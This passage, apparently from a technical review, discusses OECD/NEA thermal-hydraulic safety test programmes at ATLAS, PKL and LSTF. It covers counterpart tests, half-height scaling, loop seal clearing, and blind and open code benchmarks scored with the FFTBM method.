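| C2.3 | broken steam line, with passive feedwater |
| C3.1 | natural circulation with one steam generator shut off |
| C4.1 | small break during a station blackout |
| C4.2 | total loss of cooling during a shutdown |
| C5.1 and C5.2 | open |

Some of these tests followed directly from earlier ones. For C2.1, KAERI planned to include the long-term water supply that it had left out of B2.2. Test C3.1 examined a danger of cooling a plant through only one steam generator. The other generator stays hot, and if the pressure falls too quickly, water boils in its tubes and blocks the circulation. Researchers at PKL had studied a related problem by cooling in steps. KAERI wanted to know how fast operators could cool the plant without stopping the flow.

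Bae, Kang and colleagues report the results of C1.2 in *Integral Effect Test on Intermediate Break Loss-of-coolant Accident*. Steam from the break raised the pressure and temperature in CUBE, while condensation on the walls removed some of the heat. The pressure rose more slowly once the break began to discharge water as well as steam. Meanwhile, the emergency water refilled the core and cooled the reactor effectively.

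That last result was to be expected. The plan called for all four emergency pumps and all four injection tanks to work, which is the pessimistic assumption for the containment, whereas the pessimistic assumption for the core is that some of the pumps fail. C1.2 is therefore better evidence about the containment than about the limits of core cooling.

Members could change the programme after the project started. Test C4.2 became a simulation of a loss-of-coolant accident during a shutdown, according to *Thermal-Hydraulic Behavior of LOCA during Shutdown Operation* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2025). One of the open places went to separate-effect tests in CUBE. *Thermal-Hydraulic Behavior in Containment as Influenced by Steam Injection Location* (Lee, Bae and colleagues) describes how KAERI injected steam at a constant rate, first where a coolant pump would discharge it and then at a main steam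 line's position.

### ATLAS-4

The current project runs from January 2025 to December 2028, with ten planned tests and 20 partners from ten countries. They first met near Paris in April 2025, according to NEA's *ATLAS Phase 4 project launches to tackle challenging thermal-hydraulic safety issues*. Canada has joined since ATLAS-3 and the Czech Republic has left. The five topics are much the same as before:

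- how the reactor and containment affect each other
- passive safety systems
- natural circulation
- design extension conditions
- repeats of tests from other facilities

By the second meeting, in Lyon in October 2025, KAERI had completed the first tests. It had run the containment spray in CUBE twice. The NEA reports that the spray performed in unexpected ways but doesn't explain how. The members planned to investigate further with their codes. They also approved the specifications for the next tests, planned for late 2025 and 2026, and chose which tests to use for comparing codes.

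In April 2026 they met again in Brussels. The NEA's account mentions recent results and calculations for coming tests, but gives no figures. It also mentions small modular reactors as one type of plant to which the work is relevant.

### What members wanted and what Korea needed

The members had clear reasons of their own for two of the subjects. Regulators and plant owners disagree about how far results from a small facility apply to a power plant, and the Programme Review Group agreed to repeat LSTF accidents at ATLAS to help settle this. KAERI had suggested such repeats in its 2013 list, so this was a shared interest. Intermediate breaks mattered to regulators who were reconsidering which pipe breaks a plant must be designed for. France removed large breaks from its list of design-basis accidents in 2016, according to the NEA. The United States was working on a rule that would treat breaks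 above a certain size differently. (The Swiss paper on the ROSA-2 tests dates the American change to 2005, but Choi and colleagues describe the rule as still in preparation in 2013.)

Korea's interest is easiest to see in the passive feedwater system. Korean industry developed it to replace ordinary auxiliary feedwater completely and planned to use it in the APR+, a successor to the APR1400. Tests A1.2 and A2.1 provided evidence about that system and measurements for checking codes. KAERI used this or another passive system in two of the eight tests in the first project and three of the eight in the second, and planned to do so in four of the ten in the third. For Test C2.2, KAERI's slides list an evaluation of injection tanks for an "innovative PWR". KAERI chose the accident in C4.1 based on safety analyses for the APR1400 and the OPR1000, another Korean design.

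The NEA's project page lists the first topic of the ATLAS-2 programme as long-term cooling of a partly blocked core, but none of the eight tests covered this. The first test was instead B1.1, the small break with passive feedwater. The change may have favoured Korea as the host, but the members may equally have requested it, or KAERI may have found the original test impractical.

Korea also paid for some of the work, and Korean researchers wrote much of the published account. Kang and colleagues thank the Korean science ministry for funding their work on ATLAS-2, and a KAERI researcher, Ki-Yong Choi, drafted the NEA's summary of the first project. That summary recommends further validation of passive systems, and the ATLAS-2 summary "highly" recommends continued use of ATLAS. The project also brings prestige. In *Research on Response Methods Led by Korea for Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Kim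 reports for a Korean business newspaper that KAERI was "solely leading" the joint research.

The tests were still useful to the other members. The United Arab Emirates had bought four APR1400 reactors, so its regulator had a direct interest in a model of that plant. Other members could use the passive tests to check whether their codes handle weak natural flows, a problem in many new reactor designs. But the NEA warns that the behaviour of a passive system depends heavily on its detailed design. A regulator whose plants use a different system can learn from the tests where its code goes wrong, but it would still need other evidence that its own plants' system works.

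After the first project, the number of countries listed on the NEA's page fell from 15 to 10. Finland, Hungary, India, Russia and Sweden left, Japan switched to contributing data, and the Czech Republic joined. Two explanations for the departures seem equally plausible: some countries may have found the programme too focused on Korea, or the cost of also belonging to PKL-4 could have led them to leave.

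## The same accident run in two facilities

No integral test facility matches its power plant in every respect, and no full-size accident test exists to show how much the differences matter. The next best check is to run the same accident in a second facility. Engineers call the repeat a counterpart test if the second team scales the conditions to make the two results comparable.

### What a small facility gets wrong

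The CSNI's main reference on this problem is a state-of-the-art report by Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues (2016). Staff of the organisations that ran PKL, LSTF and ATLAS helped write it. They knew the facilities well but also had an interest in their usefulness. *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023), which summarises the report, explains that designers cannot preserve every process in an accident at once. They preserve the most important ones and accept errors, known as scaling distortions, in the rest. Different processes matter at different stages of an accident, so a facility may represent one stage well and the next one badly.

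Full-height facilities such as PKL and LSTF preserve the force that drives natural circulation, but their pipes and vessels are too narrow for their height. Narrow pipes lose extra heat to the room, their metal stores more heat per litre of water, and friction slows the water more. A narrow vessel also largely prevents the sideways flow and uneven mixing that can occur in a wide one. Each of PKL's steam generators has only 30 tubes, too few to show all the different flows that can occur side by side in a real steam generator.

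Some flows differ in kind as well as in degree between small and large facilities. In a narrow vertical pipe, steam can rise in long bubbles that almost fill the pipe. These bubbles cannot survive in a very wide pipe, so a small facility may show a type of flow that cannot occur in the plant. At the Upper Plenum Test Facility, which reproduced part of a reactor at full size, researchers found that the way rising steam holds back falling water depends strongly on scale. Earlier studies had used small facilities to examine how emergency water can escape through a large break without reaching the core. Mascari and colleagues conclude from that work that flow patterns can change at larger sizes in ways nobody can extrapolate from smaller ones.

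### The half-height rule

KAERI reduced some of these distortions by building ATLAS at half height. ATLAS is about 12 times narrower than the plant, whereas a full-height facility with the same volume would have been about 17 times narrower. But the reduced height means KAERI has to adjust every time and power level.

The adjustment follows from the physics of natural circulation. The speed settles where friction balances the difference in weight between the cold and hot columns of water:

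Δρ g L = K ρu² / 2,

where Δρ is the difference in density between the columns, g the acceleration due to gravity, L the height, K a number for the resistance of the loop, ρ the density of the water and u its speed. ATLAS runs on ordinary water at the plant's own pressures and temperatures, so ρ and Δρ stay the same. If K also stays the same, u² is proportional to L, and the rest follows for a facility of half the height:

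1. The water flows at √½, or 0.707, times the speed in the plant.
2. It covers half the distance at that speed, so each trip around the loop takes 0.5 / 0.707 = 0.707 times as long.
3. The heaters have to warm 1/288 as much water by the same number of degrees in 0.707 of the time. Their power is therefore (1/288) / 0.707, or about 1/204 of the plant's.

This rule is a simplified form of a method that Ishii and Kataoka published in 1983 and KAERI used to design ATLAS. In test A3.1, the loss of feedwater, the operators' delay of 15 minutes (900 seconds) becomes 900 × 0.707 = 636 seconds, and KAERI waited 637. The match confirms only that KAERI applied the rule, not that the rule is correct. Preliminary tests of natural circulation at ATLAS give better evidence that it is correct, because the flow fell within the range measured in real plants.

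The table applies the same arithmetic to all three facilities. "Excess slenderness" is the height scale divided by the width scale, so a model with the correct proportions would have a value of 1. The widths are overall averages, and individual pipes differ from them, especially at LSTF, where two loops represent four.

| | PKL | LSTF | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Flow area | 1/145 | 1/48 | 1/144 |
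| Width | 1/12 | 1/7 | 1/12 |
| Excess slenderness | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Speed and time | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Power | 1/145 | 1/48 | 1/204 |

ATLAS thus has slightly better proportions than LSTF, although its volume relative to its reference plant is only a sixth as large. But the rule has its own drawbacks. The heater rods are as thick as real fuel rods and half as long, so each square centimetre of their surface has to give off 1.41 times as much heat. The shorter height also doesn't make steam form or condense any faster. Bestion and colleagues therefore consider reduced height suitable for slow accidents, such as small breaks, but warn that it distorts fast ones. An intermediate break falls somewhere between the two.

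### What counts as a counterpart

Bestion and colleagues count two tests as counterparts if the teams agree on a scaling method and use it to derive the starting conditions, the break, the safety systems and the timing of the operators' actions from a single reference plant. A stricter definition would also require the two facilities to model the same plant, follow the same scaling principles and differ only in volume, but they point out that no two tests would meet it. Tests that simulate the same kind of accident without matching these conditions are called "similar tests". They help researchers understand the accident but are a poor way to measure how scale affects it.

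The practice is older than the joint projects at PKL, LSTF and ATLAS. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, four teams simulated a 6 per cent break in the cold leg without high-pressure injection. They used LSTF, France's BETHSY, Italy's SPES and the European Commission's LOBI. All four facilities were full height, but their volumes ranged from 1/712 of a plant's volume to 1/48 at LSTF.

A Taiwanese facility, IIST, provided a harder test of scaling. It is reduced in height, has about 1/400 of the volume of the plant it models, and normally operates at only 21 bar. Its team repeated a station blackout test from LSTF and a small-break test from BETHSY. In the blackout, the steam generators boiled dry, the pressure rose and the core lost its water much as at LSTF. So two facilities can differ in height, pressure and volume and still show the same main events, at least in a slow accident.

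### How steam gets past a loop seal

At ATLAS, the results of the repeated LSTF tests depended heavily on the loop seals. After a break in a cold leg, steam from the core has to pass through one of these U-shaped pipes to reach the break, and the water lying in the U blocks its way:

1. Steam collects above the core, and its pressure rises.
2. The pressure pushes down the water in the core and the water on the steam generator's side of the U.
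3. When the level in the U reaches the bottom of the bend, steam breaks through and drives the water out.
4. The pressure above the core falls, and water from the downcomer flows back into the core.

Engineers call the third step loop seal clearing. Just before it happens, the steam holds up a column of water about as tall as the rising arm of the U, so the water level in the core is lower than in the downcomer by roughly that height. Whether this uncovers the fuel depends on how deep the loop seal is and how high the core sits in the vessel.

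In an earlier 10 per cent break at LSTF, according to JAEA (2008), the weight of water in the steam generator tubes pushed the level in the core down further, because more water had collected on the inlet side than on the outlet side. The upper half of the core stayed uncovered even after the loop seals cleared, until 42 seconds after LSTF's heaters lost power.

Emergency water can also trigger the loop seals to clear. *RELAP5 Analyses of OECD/NEA ROSA-2 Project Experiments on Intermediate-Break LOCAs* (Takeda, Maruyama and colleagues, 2012) describes a 17 per cent break in the hot leg at LSTF. Cold water from the accumulators condensed steam in the cold leg, and the loop seals then cleared. When the seals clear therefore depends on the emergency systems as well as the shape of the pipes, and a counterpart test has to match both.

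### Three LSTF accidents at ATLAS

KAERI compared the geometry of the two facilities to work out the conditions for its repeat tests. All three breaks were in a cold leg. The ATLAS figures come from the NEA's summary report on the first project.

| | A5.1 | A5.2 | A4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break size | 1% | 13% | 17% |
| Emergency injection | accumulators, then low-pressure pumps | full | single failure in high- and low-pressure injection |
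| Auxiliary feedwater | delayed | none | none |
| Loop seals cleared sooner at | ATLAS | LSTF | unclear |
| Hottest rods at ATLAS | no heat-up | 589 °C | 641 °C |
| Hottest rods at LSTF | heat-up | below 589 °C | at least 685 °C |

In Test A5.1, KAERI began releasing steam from both steam generators 457 seconds after the break and cooled them by 328 degrees an hour. By the half-height rule, these figures correspond to 646 seconds and 232 degrees an hour in a full-height facility. The pressure fell as intended, and the system cooled steadily. The loop seals cleared sooner than at LSTF, and the rods did not heat up. The NEA lists the heat-up as one of the main differences between the two tests, which implies that LSTF's rods did heat up, but it doesn't give their temperature.

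It gives two reasons for the difference. The pipes that form the loop seals have different shapes in the two facilities, and the top of the core is closer to the bottom of the vessel at ATLAS, so most of the core stayed under water. Both features come from the plants that the facilities copy, which are a Korean APR1400 for ATLAS and a Westinghouse-type reactor for LSTF. Each facility may therefore represent its own plant correctly, and the result doesn't show that ATLAS is too small or that LSTF exaggerates the danger.

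The 13 per cent break complicates this explanation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) report that LSTF's core began to dry out as soon as the break opened, and that its water level dropped rapidly before the loop seals cleared. Test A5.2 followed the same broad sequence, but the loop seals cleared later at ATLAS than at LSTF, the water level in the core fell lower and the rods became hotter. ATLAS's low core, which had apparently protected it in the small break, was not enough this time.

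The order of clearing also reversed, although neither facility's pipes had changed. ATLAS cleared first after the small break and LSTF after the larger one. If geometry alone explains this, the same difference in shape must have had opposite effects in the two tests, and the NEA's summary does not try to explain why. In both tests, the facility that cleared first had the cooler core.

The 17 per cent break reproduced the rupture of an emergency injection pipe. At LSTF, the break pointed upwards from the top of the cold leg, and all emergency water entered the other loop (Bae, Kang and colleagues, 2017, *Integral Effect Test on 17% Cold Leg IBLOCA*). The accumulators ended the heat-up in both tests, but the rods at LSTF had become hotter.

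Only a minimum is known for LSTF's peak temperature. Its protection system starts to reduce the heaters' power when the hottest rod reaches 685 °C and switches them off at 730 °C. Bae and colleagues report that the system intervened, so the hottest rod must have reached at least 685 °C, 44 degrees more than at ATLAS. It might have become hotter without the intervention. The ATLAS test never triggered such a reduction.

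From that moment, the two facilities were no longer simulating the same accident. LSTF's weaker heaters made less steam, so the core kept more water and the pressure took a different course. The two tests can be compared fairly up to the power cut, but some of the difference after that comes from the cut.

KAERI attributes the higher temperature at LSTF to the clearing of the loop seals, the water level and which part of the core was dry, but the account of the clearing is hard to follow. Bae and colleagues write that it happened slowly at LSTF, but also that the difference in timing let LSTF's core refill earlier than ATLAS's. *RELAP5 uncertainty evaluation using ROSA/LSTF test data (2017)* confirms only that LSTF's core dried out before the clearing. The measured temperature difference is well established, but its cause is less certain, and the NEA recommended further analysis of the two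 intermediate breaks.

Outsiders could not check any of this at the time. The members had agreed to keep the data confidential until 2020, so Bae and colleagues divided all their results by an arbitrary number before plotting them. Readers could compare the shapes of the curves for ATLAS and LSTF but could not read off a temperature or a time. The NEA released the peak temperatures for ATLAS in 2018.

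### A full-pressure partner for PKL

PKL-2, which ended in September 2011, included one counterpart test with LSTF, Test G7.1. In this test, a small break combined with further failures threatened to melt the core, and the operators responded, as in LSTF's Test 6-1, by releasing steam from the steam generators. The members wanted to know whether this would work in time. They also wanted to compare the readings of the core exit thermocouples, which had responded late at LSTF, with the actual temperature of the rods.

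Because of PKL's pressure limit, its team starts such tests partway through the accident and uses real pressures and temperatures from that point on. The starting conditions come from a code calculation, an experiment at a full-pressure facility such as LSTF, or both. Bestion and colleagues distinguish this approach from that of some other facilities, where teams use scaled-down pressures to simulate high ones.

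Using LSTF measurements to set PKL's starting conditions can reduce PKL's dependence on the codes that its tests are meant to check. It also makes the two tests less independent, because any distortion in the early part of the LSTF test carries over to PKL. Agreement during the later, low-pressure part doesn't show whether LSTF represented the high-pressure part correctly.

At PKL, releasing steam restored the flow of heat to the steam generators and quickly lowered the primary pressure. According to the NEA, the test also showed loop seals forming and clearing, and helped the members discuss whether core exit temperature is an adequate signal for action. In its conclusions, the members' review group wrote of what "a suitable comparison" of PKL, LSTF and the codes might yet confirm. It considered the two tests useful for checking codes and models of whole plants, but did not claim that the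 two facilities had given the same answer.

PKL's Test J1.1, from ETHARINUS, and LSTF's Test 6-1 are a later pair. Their breaks had the same size and position, so they are at least similar tests. To count as counterparts, they would also need matching starting conditions, safety systems and timing.

KAERI repeated four accidents in the first two ATLAS projects, including the one in Test B5.1. It took all four from LSTF, although it had originally suggested PKL as a possible source too. One likely reason is that both LSTF and ATLAS can simulate an accident from the start at full pressure.

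### How much agreement is worth

When two facilities agree, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. If the core exit thermocouples respond late at both PKL and LSTF, for example, the delay can't be due to how one team mounted its sensors. A regulator still couldn't use the comparison to determine how many seconds the delay would last in a plant. In JAEA's test of a 10 per cent break, water falling back from the steam generators kept the thermocouples from detecting the heat-up at all. JAEA similarly cautioned that whether this would happen in a plant depends on the structures above the core, which differ from those at LSTF.

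Agreement between two facilities cannot reveal an error that both share. PKL, LSTF and ATLAS all use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Real fuel has a narrow gap between the pellets and the metal cladding, and calculations for one older type of solid heater rod suggested that a real rod would cool about five times faster, though another type of heater rod behaved much like real fuel. Limited evidence also suggests that radiation makes the metal in a reactor core easier to wet, which would help water cool it. A facility without radiation cannot reproduce this effect.

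How much a match between two facilities shows depends on how each was scaled. PKL and LSTF are both full height, and their designers scaled power in proportion to volume. A match between them is weak evidence that this method is sound, since its errors would affect both. LSTF and ATLAS use different scaling methods, so a match between them is less likely to come from a shared scaling error. Under the strict definition, a counterpart test requires identical scaling principles. That would make differences in the results easier to interpret, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the scaling is sound.

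KAERI found that ATLAS "reasonably reproduced" the order of events and the general course of pressure, temperature and flow in the intermediate breaks, but the peak temperature, on which safety limits depend, differed. There is no accepted threshold for how much distortion is too much, and Mascari and colleagues call the question controversial. They add that the answer should depend on the test's purpose, since a test can tolerate more distortion when analysts use it to check a code than when they use it to quantify the remaining error.

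Even a perfect match between the facilities would leave a gap in size between the largest one and the plant. Mascari and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee an extrapolation beyond the largest facility in a comparison. The largest of these three is LSTF, which has 1/48 of the plant's volume and about a seventh of its width. Mascari and colleagues also cite an observation that size has little effect once a facility is at least a third as large as the plant, but none of the three is close to that size.

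### Scale, design or test conditions

Disagreement is harder to interpret because it can come from the size of the facility, the design of the plant it copies, or the way the team ran the test. The ATLAS repeats involve all three. ATLAS is smaller and shorter than LSTF, it copies a different reactor, and LSTF's power cut changed the conditions of the 17 per cent break. None of the repeats can therefore isolate the effect of scale, which regulators and plant owners had been arguing about.

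The NEA's summary favours design as the explanation for the differing small-break results. That is plausible, given the measured difference in the height of the core, but it also suits the owners of both facilities because it means neither facility is wrong. KAERI could have tested the explanation by changing the loop seals at ATLAS to match those of LSTF and running the accident again. But rebuilding a facility is expensive, and a half-height loop would still have left the question of scale open.

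A cleaner comparison needs two facilities of different sizes that copy the same plant. Researchers in the United States came close in the 1970s, when they modelled the first version of Semiscale, a small electrically heated facility, on LOFT. LOFT was itself a small reactor with a nuclear core, so they could in effect compare a model with its original. PKL, LSTF and ATLAS have no such original.

Two facilities can disagree even when both model the reactor faithfully. The NEA expects the paired data on intermediate breaks to help with the "cliff-edge effect", in which a slight change in conditions makes an accident much worse. For example, if the loop seals clear a little later, the core may stay dry long enough to overheat. Close to such an edge, the two facilities may measure quite different temperatures. A regulator can learn from this disagreement that the outcome is sensitive to small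 changes, and that a single reassuring test of an intermediate break should carry little weight.

Evidence about full-size behaviour has to come from other sources. Separate-effect tests can sometimes use full-size parts, and PKL's designers based its hot legs on experiments at the full-scale Upper Plenum Test Facility. Power stations also provide some measurements, mostly from commissioning and unplanned shutdowns. These measurements need no scaling, but plants have few instruments, their owners keep much of the data private, and severe accidents are rare. The NEA's report on PKL-2 considers heat transfer in the facility's steam generator tubes representative of a real plant. It finds the results easiest to apply to German KONVOI reactors and calls for supporting calculations for other designs.

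An analyst can model ATLAS and LSTF with the same system code, give each model the correct loop seals and core height, and see whether the calculated differences match the measured ones. NRC (2023) published such a study, using TRACE to simulate the 13 per cent break in both facilities. If the code reproduces both results, design and test conditions probably explain most of the difference between them, and the analyst has some reason to trust the code at a third scale. But analysts who already know both results can adjust their models until they fit, so this agreement is less convincing than a correct prediction.

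## Predicting a test before its result is known

Members of the joint projects calculate the results of selected tests before the operating agent releases the measurements, to learn how well their codes work without hindsight. Engineers call this a blind calculation, and one made after the release an open calculation. The projects call the whole exercise a benchmark.

### How a comparison runs

The CSNI has organised comparisons of this kind since 1975 under the name "international standard problems" (ISPs). It first published its procedures for them in 1977 and revised them in 2003 after a survey, according to NEA (2004). The newest one, ISP-52, runs as follows, and the benchmarks within the PKL and ATLAS projects are similar:

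1. The operating agent runs the test and keeps the measurements closed.
2. Participants receive a description of the facility and the test's initial and boundary conditions, such as the starting pressure, the heater power and the rules for opening valves.
3. Each participant models the facility in its own code and submits its calculated curves to a coordinator.
4. The operating agent releases the measurements, and the coordinator compares them with the curves.
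5. Participants look for the reasons for their errors, revise their models and calculate the test again.
6. Some of them apply what they have learned to a power plant.

Unlike a blind calculation, the advance calculations that help members design a test use the planned conditions, which the actual test doesn't always match. For example, a calculation based on the plan for ROSA Test 5-1 would have been wrong about the loop that received too little feedwater, even if its physics were perfect.

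Blind predictions are stronger evidence for a model than matches obtained after the result is known, because the analyst has to choose many of the model's numbers, such as the coefficient for the flow through the break or the heat lost to the room. An analyst who has seen the measured curve can adjust enough of these numbers to make a model with faulty physics match it. Suppose a sound model's blind predictions are close to the measurement four times out of five, and a faulty model's only once in five. A close blind prediction is then four times as likely with the sound model. After fitting, both models come close nearly every time, so a close match is almost no evidence of which one is sound.

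Blind calculations also resemble a safety analyst's usual work, because nobody has measurements of the accident that a plant's safety case describes.

An earlier ATLAS test was the subject of ISP-50. It simulated a break across half the cross-section of a pipe that carries emergency water directly into the reactor vessel. NEA's *ATLAS Test, SB-DVI-09* (2012) gives the size of the break as 6 inches for the full-size APR1400. The exercise had a blind phase, meant to assess the leading safety codes, and then an open one. *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test*, by Choi, Baek and colleagues, counts 16 open calculations from 11 organisations, so at least one organisation submitted more than one. This is a reason for caution about open results, because an organisation that tries several versions after seeing the data has several chances to match it.

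### Fifteen participants and Test A5.1

The first ATLAS project chose Test A5.1, its repeat of a 1 per cent break at LSTF, for a benchmark. The Italian engineering firm NINE coordinated the benchmark as an in-kind contribution. NINE presented the blind phase at a meeting in Lucca in April 2016, which is covered in NEA's *Summary and Conclusions of the Joint PKL3-ATLAS Workshop on Analytical Activities* (2018). By then, NINE had results from 14 participants in nine countries, using seven codes. By the end of the benchmark, 15 participants had taken part, using eight codes.

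Most of the blind calculations correctly predicted the general course of most quantities. They commonly mispredicted how the loop seals cleared, missed details of the surge of water through the cold legs when the injection tanks emptied, and underestimated the total flow through the break.

Participants made their calculations without seeing the ATLAS measurements, but the accident had already been tested at LSTF and they could know roughly how it had gone there, so their general success is less impressive. The first fault is more interesting because the loop seals are one of the places where ATLAS differs from LSTF. Knowledge of the older test was little help with them, and might even have misled people.

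Some of the apparent errors may have come from misunderstandings about the data format rather than from the physics. The participants asked NINE to specify exactly what information they should submit about their models and results, so that such misunderstandings would not be counted as wrong predictions.

### Scoring a whole curve

NINE scored the open calculations with the Fast Fourier Transform Based Method (FFTBM), which Francesco D'Auria of the University of Pisa had proposed. A Fourier transform splits a curve into a constant part and a series of waves, from slow to fast, and gives the size, or amplitude, of each. FFTBM does this twice, once for the measured curve and once for the error, which is the calculated curve minus the measured one. It then divides one sum by the other:

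AA = Σ |ΔF(fₙ)| / Σ |F_exp(fₙ)|

Here AA is the average amplitude, ΔF the transform of the error, F_exp the transform of the measured curve and fₙ the frequencies over which both sums run. A perfect calculation scores 0, and a score of 1 means the error's amplitudes have the same sum as the measured curve's.

The coordinator calculates AA for each quantity, such as a pressure, a water level or a temperature, and combines the scores in a weighted average. The usual bands for this total are:

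| Total AA | Verdict |
|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | very good |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | good |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | poor |
| above 0.7 | very poor |

The pressure on the primary side has a stricter limit of its own, 0.1, because so much else in an accident depends on it.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that a thermocouple on a heater rod reads 300, 300, 600 and 300 °C at four equally spaced times. One calculation gives 300 °C throughout and so misses the heat-up. A second gives 300, 300, 300 and 600 °C, which has the right peak temperature but one step late.

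Four values a, b, c and d give three amplitudes to add up. The constant part is |a + b + c + d|, the slow wave is √((a − c)² + (b − d)²) and the fast wave is |a − b + c − d|.

| | Constant part | Slow wave | Fast wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured curve | 1,500 | 300 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Error, heat-up missed | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Error, heat-up one step late | 0 | 424 | 600 | 1,024 |

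The first calculation missed a 300-degree heat-up, but its score of 900 / 2,100 = 0.43 is better than the 1,024 / 2,100 = 0.49 of the second, which predicted the heat-up a little late. Both scores would count as "good" if the bands applied to a single curve, though a regulator would surely prefer the second calculation.

The score also depends on where the temperature scale starts. Every temperature is 273 higher in kelvin than in Celsius, which adds 4 × 273 = 1,092 to the constant part of the measured curve but doesn't change the error. In kelvin, the calculation that missed the heat-up scores 900 / 3,192 = 0.28, or "very good".

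(Four points are far fewer than anyone would use, and a real total averages over many quantities, so the effect in practice is less crude. But averaging can hide a missed heat-up too, if pressures and water levels elsewhere come out well.)

The weights are another weakness, because someone has to decide how much each quantity counts. When the members of PKL-4 and ATLAS-2 met in Barcelona in 2018, they found FFTBM valuable but wanted clearer guidance on its weights and on what its indicators mean, according to NEA's *Summary and Conclusions of the Joint PKL-ATLAS Workshop on Analytical Activities* (2022). The method is still useful because it covers the whole curve and applies the same calculation to everyone, whereas an expert comparing two lines on a graph may be more lenient towards their own team's prediction.

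In the A5.1 benchmark, almost all the open calculations fell in the "good" range, as did every calculation of the primary pressure. The NEA reports that the overall score dropped by a few per cent, presumably between the blind and the open phase. If so, seeing the data helped very little, either because the blind calculations were already good or because their errors barely affected the score. Errors in the clearing of the loop seals could quite possibly have had little effect on the score, because the clearing can be over quickly in a long test.

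A5.1 was also a mild test. The rods at ATLAS never heated up, so participants could do well on rod temperature by predicting no heat-up.

### Blackouts that last for hours

PKL-3 had a harder benchmark. Test H2.2 simulated a station blackout in which the core heated up twice. The host had arranged the test so that its main events came one after another, which makes it easier to trace each effect to its cause:

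1. The steam generators boiled dry, and the system lost water through the pressuriser until the core heated up.
2. The team lowered the primary pressure, and the accumulators injected water and cooled the core for a while.
3. The core heated up again.
4. The team fed water to the steam generators, which brought the pressure down further. More water from the accumulators and the pressuriser then cooled the core.

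The University of Pisa compared blind calculations from ten organisations in eight countries. Most reproduced the main events, but the timing and height of the two heat-ups varied widely, and some participants did not predict the second. The accident also tended to run faster in the calculations than in the PKL test.

Long accidents are hard to predict because errors accumulate. In H2.2 many actions depended on earlier events, so a calculation that had the steam generators drying out too soon was likely to predict everything that followed too early as well. Heat loss to the room was one common source of error. Participants also made simple mistakes. According to the NEA, most of the blind calculations would have been better with the correct volumes for PKL and the correct starting conditions, such as the water levels in the accumulators.

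The models also have to represent the core exit thermocouples accurately. Calculations presented in Lucca confirmed that system codes tend to underestimate the delay between the hottest rod heating up and these sensors responding, which was also seen in ROSA Test 6-1. If the simulated sensors respond too soon, the simulated operators also act too soon, and the core looks safer than it is. The participants recommended further work to confirm an earlier conclusion that the underestimate is not a safety concern for emergency procedures.

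Test J4.2 in the ETHARINUS project simulated another blackout, this time in a plant with a safety condenser, a passive system for removing heat. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya coordinated the benchmark, and the two researchers who led it also calculated the test. In *Benchmarking on the performance of system codes to reproduce a long SBO*, a paper accepted for publication in 2026, Freixa, Martínez-Quiroga and colleagues report "significant discrepancies" in the blind phase, both between the calculations and the measurements and among the 11 participating organisations. They attribute these to the complexity and length of the accident, the strong influence of heat losses, and cliff-edge effects.

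That verdict deserves some weight because the people who reached it include staff of Framatome, which ran the test, and of several organisations whose own predictions had been inaccurate.

In the open phase, completed in 2024 according to the NEA, the participants made similar corrections to their models. Most worked on the heat losses and the overall heat balance. Such corrections improve the model of PKL, but they don't necessarily improve a calculation for a power plant, which loses far less heat in proportion to its size. So a much better match in the open phase may be little evidence of the code's value for a plant.

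If heat losses caused much of the blind error, the blind results make the codes look worse than they would be for a plant. According to the 2018 workshop, though, heat losses might matter even in a plant if an accident lasts long enough. A regulator would want to know how much error remains once everybody uses the right heat losses. For H2.2, the participants concluded that correcting the heat losses would not remove all the discrepancies.

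### When all the codes are wrong together

A benchmark at ROCOM, the model reactor vessel in Dresden, tested how cold emergency water mixes with still water in the vessel. Two groups used programs that calculate three-dimensional flow in detail, and three used system codes with a coarser three-dimensional model. The detailed calculations took about a week of computing. The system codes took from tens of seconds to ten hours and did about as well.

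All five calculations overestimated how thoroughly the water mixed, and their results were off by 20 to 30 per cent. A regulator who had only the calculations might have been reassured by their agreement. The measurements revealed the shared error, which the participants could not fully explain. They did rule out the flow meter as the cause, because its total for each run was within 0.5 per cent of a separate measurement of the injected water.

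The participants concluded that the system codes could calculate this kind of mixing with good confidence but that other accidents would need their own benchmarks. The second claim is easier to accept than the first, because whether an error of 20 to 30 per cent is tolerable depends on what the calculation is for.

### The same code in different hands

Two teams can simulate the same test with the same code and get different answers, which engineers call the user effect. Users of a system code must decide how to divide the facility into volumes, which optional models to switch on and how to read an ambiguous specification.

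Some of these decisions matter much more than others. For the ROCOM test, a model with 64 sectors around the vessel predicted the mixing no better than one with 32. But for natural circulation tests at PKL, the Belgian safety organisation Bel V modelled the steam generator tubes with seven different lengths, and it strongly recommended using more to predict when circulation stops.

The user effect makes it hard to tell what a benchmark has tested. The NEA notes that "some codes or code users" could not capture the severe heat-up in LSTF's test of a 17 per cent break. PKL-4 therefore ran a similar break, Test i2.2, and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya compared blind calculations from 12 participants in eight countries. The rods at PKL heated up only slightly, however, which Framatome attributed to different pressure losses around the system. Participants could learn how their codes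 handled a mild heat-up, but the question about the severe one at LSTF stayed largely open.

An organiser can separate the effect of the user from that of the code by having many teams calculate one test with one code. *Comparison of Blind and Open Calculation Results for Top-Slot Break LOCA* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2022) describes a Korean exercise that came close to this. Thirteen organisations calculated an ATLAS test of a break at the top of a cold leg, and eight of them used the same Korean code, MARS-KS. Differences among those eight must come mainly from the users and their models. The test was demanding for such a comparison because the loop seals cleared in several separate episodes. In the opposite design, one team uses two codes, as when the Russian company OKBM calculated PKL's Test i2.2 with both RELAP and a Russian code, KORSAR.

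Open calculations can hide the user effect, because each team may reach the measured curve by changing something different. For this reason, the members of the first ROSA project used a questionnaire to compare their models of Test 6-1, and also compared their results. The analysts' usual adjustment is to the flow through the break. This is reasonable if the aim is to study what happens in the core once the right amount of water has left, but the result is then not evidence that the code can predict the flow through a break in a plant.

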